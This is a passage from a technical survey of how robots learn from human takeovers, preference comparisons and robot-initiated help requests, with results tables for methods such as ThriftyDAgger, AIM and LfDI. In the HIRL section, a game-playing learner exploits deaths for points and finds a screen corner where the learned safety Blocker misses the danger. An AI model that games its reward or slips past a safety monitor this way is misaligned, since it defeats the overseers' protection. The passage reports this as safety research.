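*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) replaced this matching with ratings. One of the researchers followed the robot for about 30 minutes and pressed a button whenever it drove badly. The software recorded a rating twice a second and counted it as approval if the button wasn't pressed. From these ratings, a network learned to predict how a person would rate each group of settings in the current situation, and the robot used the group with the highest predicted rating.

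The average times to get through the courses, with five runs for each entry, were:

| Experiment and course | Default settings | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, training course | 134 s | 71 s | – |
| First experiment, new course | 109 s | 59 s | – |
| Second experiment, training course | 143 s | 80 s | 75 s |
| Second experiment, new course | 151 s | 86 s | 84 s |

Both methods clearly beat the default settings. The difference between APPLI and APPLE is small compared with the variation between runs, so ratings worked about as well as matching. However, APPLE's settings came from APPLI's takeovers, and without a reasonably good collection to choose from it usually failed to learn. The person who gave ratings was choosing between options that someone else's driving had created. (Rough tuning by hand could also supply the options.)

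APPLE also assumes that a rating does not depend on how the robot usually drives, which the dog experiment contradicts. This may matter little with only five groups of settings. Counting silence as approval is riskier, because a distracted rater would be recorded as approving of everything.

Keeping the planner limits the damage from a bad lesson. A poor correction can change only eight planner settings, rather than altering a neural network's steering in any way, and the planner still checks each path against the laser scan. The confidence check, which can return the planner to its default settings, adds protection. In a test with 300 simulated environments, the researchers used only the two takeovers where the robot had been stuck, which teach slow driving in tight spaces. A robot that always used these learned settings was significantly slower than the default planner in 50 per cent of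 the environments. With the confidence check, that fell to 4 per cent. The protection is incomplete because one of the eight settings is the padding around obstacles, and the planner can avoid only what its sensor detects.

### Turning "A is better than B" into a reward

A rating of +1 may mean different things to different people, or to the same person an hour later. It is often easier to say which of two drives is better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017)* introduced a method that turns such choices into a reward. People watch two short clips and pick the better one, call them equal or say that they can't compare them. A network, the *reward model*, assigns a reward to every step, and the method assumes that

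probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(total reward of B − total reward of A)).

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Suppose a robot waits for a pedestrian in clip A, but squeezes past and arrives sooner in clip B. The reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 3, so the formula predicts that a person will choose A 27 per cent of the time. If the person chooses A, the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising A's total and lowering B's. If the totals become 3 and 2, the prediction rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. If people prefer waiting in four out of five such pairs, the gap between the totals settles at ln 4, or about 1.39. The robot then practises with an ordinary learning algorithm, using the reward model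 to score each step instead of a hand-written reward formula.

The formula assumes that people make choices in a particular way. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong, using simulated raters who compared a robot's actions among simulated pedestrians. Some raters judged an action by its average outcome, while others gave distorted weight to gains, losses and probabilities. In each case, the learner whose assumptions matched the rater recovered the reward better. If real people are especially bothered by a small chance of a collision, a learner that assumes they judge actions by their average outcome will misinterpret their choices.

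Preference pairs can also come from takeovers, as in the sidewalk experiments that He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, describe.

### Courtesy without a formula

Comparisons are most useful for navigation among people, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) quotes a reward used in earlier systems. The robot gets 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. It gets −0.1 plus half the distance in metres when it is within 20 centimetres of a person, and 0 otherwise. A robot that passes 21 centimetres from a person therefore gets no penalty, and neither does one that keeps spinning round to avoid people.

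The FAPL method learned a reward from 1,500 comparisons by ten students and professionals in robotics. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, and the software chose pairs for which the result of the comparison was hard to predict. The clips came from simulated exploration and from 500 demonstrations by the researchers, so that raters saw good driving as well as bad.

Among ten simulated pedestrians, the robot trained with FAPL was within 30 centimetres of someone 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for the least intrusive robot trained with the hand-written reward. It also took slightly less time (30.1 seconds against 32.5). The comparison slightly favours FAPL, because the hand-written reward has no penalty between 20 and 30 centimetres and the robots that used it had no demonstrations from the team. But a test with a real robot gave similar results. Ten people walked around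 it without knowing which policy controlled it, and those who had come close to it found FAPL's driving the most comfortable. One participant liked that it "turned right to give me enough space before I got close".

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) asked annotators simpler questions about real recordings. The annotators looked at images from a robot's camera, recorded while a person drove the robot around a university campus. They answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. The answers covered about 107,000 images, to which the team added about 33,000 of its own. Annotators could carry their answers forward until the scene changed, so they made far fewer separate judgements than there were images.

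Software then turned the answers into a ranking of 25 possible commands. The driver's command came first unless the annotator had reported danger, in which case a slower command with a sharper turn did. The answers also influenced the order of the rest. Much of the information in the rankings therefore comes from the original driver. HALO learns its reward from these rankings with an extension of the logistic formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of 25, then the best of the remaining 24, and so on.

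To test it, the team wrote a reward by hand with terms for distance to the goal, heading, smoothness and closeness to obstacles. The HALO version kept the goal and heading terms and replaced the others with the learned reward. The same algorithm trained a policy with each, and a wheeled Husky robot made ten runs per policy in each place:

| Successful runs out of 10 | Hand-written reward | HALO | Conventional planner |
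|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crosswalk | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Pedestrians in low light | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Hallway with glass walls | 0 | 8 | 0 |

HALO succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, compared with 6 for the hand-written reward. The gap is too large to be chance, though another hand-written reward might have done better. The conventional planner, which involves no learning, matched HALO outdoors and in low light but failed in the hallway because its lidar didn't detect the glass. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered, since a second algorithm succeeded in only 9 of 30 runs with HALO's reward. HALO's robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view.

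Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider human labels expensive and subjective, so in *SPLC* a program, not people, compared 2,000 pairs of simulated drives by a fixed rule. A drive without a collision beats one with a collision. If that doesn't decide it, the drive that made more progress towards the goal wins, with a label of 70 per cent. Entering people's danger zones more often can reduce this to about 62 per cent but can never reverse the preference, so a robot that gets a centimetre further is rated better even if it crowds everyone on the way. The rule is another hand-written formula, expressed as comparisons instead of points.

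The team trained policies from recorded data with three standard algorithms and tested each in 500 simulated drives among six pedestrians. They also included a reward learned from comparisons that people had labelled:

| Successful drives | Hand-written reward | Human-labelled comparisons | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

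With IQL, the results differed by only a few drives, which could easily be chance. With CQL, both learned rewards did far better than the hand-written one. With TD3BC, the robot trained on human labels was overcautious. It collided less often than with the hand-written reward (7 per cent against 13) but ran out of time in 31 per cent of its drives. The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice of reward. The test measured collisions, progress and time, which are nearly the same things the rule covers, so SPLC's lead is weak evidence of courtesy. In a real-world demonstration, a TurtleBot4 reached its goal among five pedestrians.

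### Somewhere safe to make mistakes

A rating comes after the robot has acted, so it does not prevent a collision. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 10 to 40 centimetres before even a prompt rating arrives. The robot therefore has to train in simulation or learn from recordings, unless something else keeps it from crashing, as APPLE's planner does.

FAPL's robot explored in simulation for 3,000 episodes before its main training began. In SPLC's simulated data, almost a quarter of the drives ended in a collision. Real recordings, by contrast, contain few dangerous situations because a competent driver rarely gets into them. HALO recorded about 100 extra drives that stopped just before the robot would have crashed or done something unsafe, so that annotators could see the danger approaching.

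People can also judge paths that no robot has driven, such as one that leads into a glass wall. In *CHOP*, a study of obstacle avoidance, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) drew four possible paths on each recorded image: the one the robot took, the same path rotated to the left and to the right, and a fourth that took account of an annotator's suggestion. Eight annotators made over 1.1 million comparisons of these paths and agreed with each other about four times in five. The resulting reward model predicted 83 per cent of people's choices on new recordings.

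The team used this reward to retrain three navigation networks and tested them on a four-legged robot among pedestrians, with no separate obstacle avoidance. Networks that only imitated the recorded drives reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, while the retrained ones reached it in 25. Collisions and safety interventions together fell from about one per run to one every five runs.

A designer can also prevent people's preferences from overriding collision avoidance. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), people state their wishes in ordinary language, such as asking the robot to keep more distance in a particular room. Language models store each wish as a readable rule and convert it into weights for speed, efficiency and distance from people. The navigation policy has already learned to respond to these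 weights, so it needs no retraining. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions remain fixed requirements.

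## Who decides when the person takes over, and how can the watching be reduced?

In most of the experiments with takeovers so far, a person watched the robot continuously and decided when to step in. Researchers call this *human-gated*. The intervention rate understates how much of the person's time this takes, because the driver who controlled HACO's car for 28 per cent of the steps also had to watch the other 72 per cent. In a *robot-gated* system, software alerts the person when the robot needs help, and the person can do something else until then. This is difficult because the software has to detect trouble before anyone has pointed it out.

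### Setting a threshold from takeovers

HG-DAgger, the method that copies only the person's corrections, is human-gated. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed it because the original DAgger can pass control back and forth at random, which a driver may feel as a lag in the steering. In HG-DAgger, the driver takes over by turning the wheel, keeps control for as long as necessary and presses a button to hand it back.

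The method also measures how uncertain the policy was at each takeover. The policy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task and whose commands the software averages. Suppose five networks propose steering −20, −13, 0, +15 and +18 degrees with a box straight ahead. The average is 0, which leads into the box, but the wide spread shows that the policy is uncertain. On a familiar bend, all five might propose between 9 and 11 degrees. Kelly and colleagues call this spread the policy's *doubt* and calculate it from the variance of the commands.

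They set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of the takeovers. If the doubt at eight successive takeovers was 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.28, the threshold is 0.30, the average of the last two. The earlier takeovers don't count because they happened under cruder versions of the policy.

In a simulated test, the trained car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. It collided 0.6 times per kilometre when it started from positions with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 times per kilometre when doubt was above the threshold. The team had limited both groups to fairly safe positions, so the threshold separated situations that looked much alike.

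They also tested a real car among simulated obstacles. The car trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. With DAgger it collided once and left the road once, and with behaviour cloning it collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger and behaviour cloning drives covered only about a kilometre each, too little to rank the methods reliably.

Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the finished policy, not to call for help, so the driver still had to watch throughout training. They warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

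### Disagreement, novelty and risk

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let doubt decide who has control. The robot may act only if

doubt ≤ χ and (robot's action − expert's action)² ≤ τ,

where χ and τ are limits that the designer chooses. Otherwise the expert acts. The second condition requires an action from the expert at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, so this rule makes training safer without giving the expert a rest.

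The team compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, with programs as experts. The condition based on the network's uncertainty worked better than the one based on the difference between its action and the expert's. An untrained network may choose the expert's action by chance in an unfamiliar place, and the second condition alone would then leave it in control.

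Using disagreement among the networks as a warning assumes that unfamiliar places are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert must pass close to danger. After many passes through a narrow doorway, for example, the networks agree on how to steer, but a small steering error still causes a collision.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore added an estimate of risk. Their robot asks for help in two cases:

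- *Novelty*, the disagreement within the ensemble, is above its threshold.
- *Risk*, which is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task, is above its threshold.

A separate network learns the chance of success as a Q-value, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The supervisor chooses a budget, such as takeover requests at 1 per cent of steps, and the software sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the states the robot has visited lie above it. Control returns to the robot once its action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for visited states. This standard is stricter than the one for starting a takeover, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

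The budget limits how often the robot asks, but not how long the person has to help. This made a large difference when a simulated robot arm learned to place a ring over a peg:

| Training over 10,000 steps | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 124 | 84 |
| Steps under human control | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Average length of a takeover | 14 steps | 49 steps |
| Success without help afterwards | 57% | 73% |

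With a budget of 1 per cent, the person controlled the arm for 42 per cent of the steps. The extra human data may therefore have contributed to ThriftyDAgger's better result, along with the timing of the requests. Both triggers seem to matter, since success fell to 49 per cent when the team removed either one.

Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

burden = number of takeovers × (steps lost in switching + steps per takeover).

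By the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch counts as more than about 61 steps. But the formula leaves out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching.

### How tiring is it to watch, or to be interrupted?

Hoque and colleagues also measured the demands these arrangements place on people. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robot arms with four methods. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three arms and chose when to step in. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching memory game until a chime called them to help. Two of these methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, call the person when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger waits for closer agreement before returning control.

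| Method | Takeovers | Seconds at the controls | Robot tasks completed | Pairs found in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With HG-DAgger, participants had to pay attention for the whole session, which lasted 793 seconds on average. They found it more mentally demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger or LazyDAgger. They also gave poor ratings to SafeDAgger, which interrupted them about three times as often as ThriftyDAgger, often in situations similar to ones they had just handled. Letting the robot decide when the person takes over therefore helps only if it seldom interrupts them.

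The study probably overstates the advantage for someone supervising a single robot, because watching three at once is harder. The arms could also wait in a queue until the person was free. A delivery robot can often stop and wait too, but a car in moving traffic can't.

### Predicting whether the person would step in

An ensemble may disagree where the robot drives well, or agree on a mistake. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each from simulated driving. On a bend that the car could already handle, the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the threshold for requesting help. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the disagreement stayed below the threshold, although the expert would have intervened.

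The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns a value that predicts whether the person would step in. It resembles the proxy value in PVP with the signs reversed. In every state where the person has driven, the person's action gets the target −1. The current policy's action in that state gets +1 if it differs from the person's by more than a limit ε, and no label otherwise. As in PVP, a reward-free update spreads the values to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it is in trouble.

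Training then goes as follows:

1. For the first two drives, the supervisor watches and takes over as usual. The software trains the first version of the value on this data.
2. The software sets a threshold so that 5 per cent of the robot's own recorded steps have values above it.
3. The robot drives alone and asks for help when the value of its proposed action exceeds the threshold.
4. The supervisor drives until the squared difference between the two actions is no larger than ε, which is the average squared difference in the recorded corrections.
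5. After the demonstration, the software updates the policy, the value and the threshold, and the robot drives on.

Suppose the supervisor commands a steering of −0.5 and a throttle of 0.1, while the robot proposes −0.3 and 0.2. The squared difference is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If ε is 0.06, the robot gets control back.

Cai and colleagues expect requests to become rarer because the values fall as the robot improves. This can't be the whole explanation, since the threshold is a percentile and would fall with the values. But the recorded steps also include places that only the early policy visited. If these places have the highest values, a better policy that avoids them will ask on fewer than 5 per cent of its steps. On a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, the car asked for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps and didn't ask at all after 4,000, while ThriftyDAgger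 was still asking near both kinds of obstacle.

In the main experiment, in MetaDrive, each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention. For the human-gated methods, every training step counted, because someone would have had to watch it. For the robot-gated methods, only the steps under the supervisor's control counted:

| Method | Who decides | All training steps | Steps driven by the supervisor | Test drives completed |
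|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | supervisor | 2,000 | 900 | 61% |
| PVP | supervisor | 2,000 | 400 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | robot | 3,600 | 2,000 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 9,500 | 2,000 | 58% |
| AIM | robot | 7,700 | 1,900 | 82% |

AIM came close to its supervisor, which completed 84 per cent. The supervisor was needed for about a quarter of the training steps, so AIM saved roughly three quarters of the watching a human-gated method would have required over the same distance. It did not reduce the driving, since its supervisor drove almost five times as many steps as PVP's and about as many as ThriftyDAgger's. The abstract reports a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency, but in this comparison AIM learned a better policy with about the same amount of help.

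In a second task, a simulated agent had to find its way through a series of rooms and open the doors. AIM also needed less help here, succeeding in 63 per cent of tests after 400 steps of demonstration, compared with 42 per cent for ThriftyDAgger after 2,000.

In both experiments, the supervisor was a trained policy rather than a person, so it was available immediately and never got tired. During the first two drives, it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, the same rule on which AIM's labels are based. Real people may behave differently. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, stalled progress predicted takeovers better than bad actions did. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested AIM with human supervisors, who may also make mistakes.

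### A classifier that takes over from the supervisor

With AIM, software learns when to call a person. Another approach is to train software to do the person's job, as the IARL team did for its simulated drone. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied whether this approach could let a learner practise without ever causing a catastrophe, which they defined as an outcome the supervisor considers unacceptable even at the start of training.

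The experiments used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Each can be avoided at the last moment, so the supervisor only had to recognise the danger and didn't need to play well.

Their method, called HIRL, had three stages:

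1. For about four hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. Before each action took effect, they could block it and substitute a safe one. The learner received a penalty for every blocked action.
2. The team trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it. They set its threshold low, accepting many needless blocks in order to miss as few dangerous actions as possible.
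3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the learner practised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed on duty throughout.

Without supervision, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked with other learners, including one that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

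For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained learners that received the penalty but were not blocked after the first stage. These learners never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the learner forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. It stopped attempting such actions when the team ended its training and removed the randomness from its choices. A robot that continues to learn may therefore need a safeguard long after it seems to have learned to avoid a danger.

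Road Runner was harder because there were more ways to die and because the learner could gain points by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level and collect more points there than on the unfamiliar second level. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer caught it. The corner looked different from the rest of the game, and the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Deaths then rose almost to the level seen without supervision.

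The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000, compared with one per 200 without supervision. The improved Blocker prevented about 98 per cent of the deaths, but the goal was to prevent them all.

### Why the labour grows as the robot improves

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

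time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. This comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

A person must watch for much longer to collect examples of catastrophes when the learner already avoids most of them. Once the Pong learner had improved, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 111 days of continuous watching. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need two and a half years to check them at 0.8 seconds each. Saunders and colleagues estimate that it would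 take at least a year and conclude that their version of the method would not scale to such environments.

Navigation has the same problem, because a robot that rarely errs provides few examples of errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately seeking out dangerous situations, possibly in simulation, and developing classifiers that need fewer examples. HALO's extra drives towards danger were a small-scale version of the first idea.

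### Handing over the recovery as well

The Blocker can stop a bad action, but a robot that is stuck also needs a way out. UniIntervene, which Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested on a robot arm, learns both when to step in and how to recover. It estimates how close the task is to completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for a lack of progress:

risk = (1 − current estimate) × sum of recent shortfalls in progress.

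Suppose the estimate should rise by 0.02 per step but has been stuck at 0.4 for three steps. The shortfalls add up to 0.06, and the risk is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 (ignoring a small discount on older steps). If the estimate were stuck at 0.9, the risk would be only 0.006. When the risk is high enough, the software searches its records of earlier interventions for a similar failure and a better state that followed it. A second policy then steers the arm towards that state.

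On five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6 per cent of the training steps, compared with 34.3 per cent under the leading human-gated method. The trained policies succeeded in 88 of 100 tests, compared with 81 of 100 for the human-gated method, a difference that could be due to chance.

The recovery skills in UniIntervene are fixed before training starts. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues published a successor, UniIntervene++, which learns during training whether to leave the policy in control, guide the arm back to a demonstrated path, or run a programmed plan for the task. It regularly withholds help for a while to check what the policy can do alone. On one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

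People controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of the training steps, but some form of assistance, almost all of it automated, was active for 56 per cent. Without the programmed plan, the policy failed completely on both tasks where the team tested this. The method therefore replaces much of the supervisor's work with a programmer's, and someone must still watch the robot and be ready to override it in an emergency.

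*Reward-DAgger* (2026) also bases requests for help on progress, using a general-purpose model that should not need new training for each task. For navigation, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that learns from recorded data to request help only when help is likely to be useful. Asking for help based on progress works well when a robot is stuck or slow, but not when it is driving quickly towards a glass door, because its progress looks good until it hits the door.

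### Alert people and confident robots

A person who watches continuously can notice a glass door, or a child about to run into the road, even if nothing in the robot's training suggests a problem. A robot-gated system depends on the robot's own estimates, and *Physical AI* makes the same point about requests based on novelty and risk. Five networks that use the same lidar will probably all treat the glass as open space. They will then disagree little, and no choice of threshold will make the robot ask for help. Lower thresholds help only with hazards that cause some doubt, and they lead to the frequent interruptions that made SafeDAgger frustrating.

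A person watching the robot has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, and still needs time to respond when something does. The 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong gives a rough sense of the delay, although it is a working pace in a slowed-down game and not a measured reaction time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres in that time. Someone who has been doing other work when the robot calls must also switch screens and take in the scene. PPL's forecast of the robot's path can give a watching supervisor earlier warning, but it doesn't reduce the time they spend watching.

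Few studies of navigation measure these demands on people directly. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) uses a design that could help measure them. Operators with different levels of experience supervise a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. Every operator sees the same recorded behaviour until they intervene, so differences in when they intervene must come from the operators. The study also examines whether operators, particularly novices, prefer a robot that asks for help.

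The two arrangements can be combined, as in AIM, where a person watches the first drives and the robot asks for help afterwards. Saunders and colleagues propose repeating the watched periods as the learner's behaviour changes, and letting the person rest while the learner is in familiar territory far from danger. To prevent catastrophes, they require that whenever a new kind of danger appears, the software either blocks the action or makes sure a person is watching.

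## What happens when the guidance is late or wrong?

A person who watches the robot continuously can still get the guidance wrong in four ways, each of which puts a different error into the training data. If they take over late, after the robot has been going wrong for a while, their correction applies to the wrong steps. If they take over when the robot would have managed alone, they mark good driving as bad. If they miss a hazard, dangerous steps look approved. If they step in on time but drive badly, they give the robot a bad example to copy.

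### Six steps late

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 1 metre a second and makes ten decisions a second, so each step covers 10 centimetres. It drives well for ten steps, then starts to veer towards the kerb at step 11. The supervisor needs 0.6 seconds to notice and react, and has control from step 17. By then the robot has made six bad decisions and travelled 0.6 metres. Three simple ways of labelling this drive give different results:

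| Steps | What happened | Copying the corrections | RLIF's penalty | Marking the last seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | robot drove well | no label | 0 | good |
| 10 | robot drove well | no label | 0 | bad |
| 11–15 | robot veered | no label | 0 | bad |
| 16 | robot veered | no label | −1 | bad |
| 17 onwards | person drove | copied | 0 | – |

A robot that copies the corrections learns to get away from the kerb, but not to avoid heading there. RLIF's penalty can spread from step 16 to the earlier steps through the Q-values, but this takes more data. HACO applies its cost even later, at step 17. Marking seven steps as bad covers all six mistakes but also includes step 10, which was harmless. If the supervisor reacts in 0.3 seconds next time, the same rule will mark four harmless steps as bad.

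### Backdating the correction

*Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018) gives two reasons for looking at the steps before a takeover. The person needs time to react, and a mistake usually builds up over several steps. Bi, Xiao and colleagues taught a small remote-controlled car to drive among pedestrians on campus paths, at a walking pace of 1.2 to 1.5 metres a second and with ten decisions a second.

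Their method, Learn-from-Intervention DAgger, keeps the robot's most recent steps in a queue. If nobody intervenes, the algorithm discards old steps as they leave the queue. When the person takes over, the algorithm measures the difference between the person's command and the robot's, changes the commands in the queue to reduce the error, and adds the altered steps to the training data. The team tried linear, exponential and logarithmic rules for spreading the error backwards, and the linear rule worked best.

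In the kerb example, suppose the robot proposes driving straight at step 17 and the person steers 28 degrees left. A linear rule over seven steps could change the recorded steering by 24 degrees at step 16, 20 at step 15, and so on down to 4 at step 11 and 0 at step 10, which was harmless and keeps its original command. But the rule makes its smallest change at step 11, where the mistake began, and it works only if a weaker version of the late swerve would have been right earlier.

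Bi and colleagues started with a policy that copied human driving, then improved it over several rounds of interventions. On four roads outside the training data, the car tried 20 times per policy to get past oncoming pedestrians and to stop for crossing ones. It succeeded more often after each round. Since each round also added data, the improvement doesn't show how much the backdating contributed.

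### Driving that is good enough

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also learns from the stretches in which nobody intervenes. EIL assumes that the person tolerates any driving that is good enough, even if they would have driven differently, and takes over as soon as the driving is no longer good enough.

The algorithm learns a cost for every action in every state, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest cost. The log provides three kinds of constraint:

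- Steps well before a takeover, or in a drive without one, should cost no more than a threshold B.
- The last steps before a takeover should cost more than B.
- At steps under human control, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

With B = 0, an uneventful step with a cost of −0.4 already meets its constraint, so the algorithm doesn't adjust that cost. If the same step came just before a takeover, it would add 0.4 to the loss, and training would raise its cost. The algorithm needs less data because it doesn't have to learn how good each acceptable action is.

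The longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), tests this on a one-tenth-scale car. The car plans 15 steps ahead, about 3 metres, and the team marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 because the planning distance mattered more than the supervisor's reaction time, so another robot may need a different number.

On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human driving to learn to avoid collisions, while EIL needed 311. HG-DAgger also needed half as much driving in total. However, its final policy wove from side to side, because it had copied only the jerky recoveries. Its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier than EIL's, which was close to the person's in smoothness. Spencer and colleagues constructed an example in which a learner copies every recovery perfectly but never learns to avoid the situations that require one.

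*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses EIL's division of states into good and bad in a driving function that adapts to its driver. It leaves out EIL's learning method on the grounds that such methods work well only if people intervene consistently.

### Recording how late the person was

If the delay varies a lot, a short window misses the mistake and a long one blames good driving. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, therefore ask the supervisor how late each takeover was. People are bad at estimating seconds, so the supervisor chooses one of four levels, either at the time or afterwards:

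1. The robot has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It has made a serious mistake and will crash within ten steps if nobody intervenes, or it has slowed down a lot or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It will crash or leave the road unless someone intervenes immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the person can no longer prevent it.

The method Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI) assumes that the person watching the robot adds up its recent errors and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold was 3 in stretch A, which ended in a takeover, and 2 in stretch B, which the person watched without taking over. The errors in A must total more than 3 and those in B at most 2, so A is worse. If the threshold had been 1 in A and 3 in B, the takeover would not show which stretch was worse, because A could total 1.5 and B 2.5.

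A network learns a cost for each step from many such pairs, using the same logistic formula as for human preferences. A single pair doesn't identify the bad step in A. But if some steps in A resemble steps from stretches without a takeover, the network can learn that they are harmless and assign the cost to other steps. The policy then learns to copy the person's corrections and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else.

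The pairs alone don't define the costs precisely enough, so the team also adds random errors of known size to the person's commands and trains the network to give each altered command a cost equal to its error. Without this step, 99 per cent of the simulated highway drives ended early.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervision in a simple driving simulator viewed from above. Delays occurred without any prompting. Sometimes the supervisor reacted too slowly, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. The table shows how often a test drive ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

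| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Left turn at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

LfDI's advantage is large on the highway, but at the junction it is small compared with the variation in the results. LfDI also had the most interventions to learn from on the highway, where the supervisor made over 2,200. When the team replaced the supervisor's grades with the level they had asked the supervisor to aim for, early endings on the highway rose from 34 to 58 per cent. The method therefore needs fairly honest and accurate grades, although it still did better than the other methods with the rough ones.

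EIL failed on every highway drive, even though Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. They attribute this to EIL having labeled steps as good that only looked safe because the person reacted late. They tested their own adaptation of EIL, and it did better than HG-DAgger at the roundabout, so the comparison shows only that the method is weak under long delays.

The highway comparisons don't isolate the effect of delay, because the methods also differ in other ways. To measure that effect, the team used a simulated humanoid robot with a program as its supervisor. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. Its score fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, so the robot learned less from late corrections.

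### Moving the correction earlier

Another remedy for delay is to work out what the driver should have done a few seconds earlier. Ren and colleagues shifted the corrections in their road-driving logs to earlier moments, keeping a shifted copy only if its initial speed was within 5 metres a second of the car's and its heading within 30 degrees. Some copies still left the road, for example on a sharply curved ramp, because the shape of the manoeuvre no longer matched the bend. In such cases, the car's own plans provided other options.

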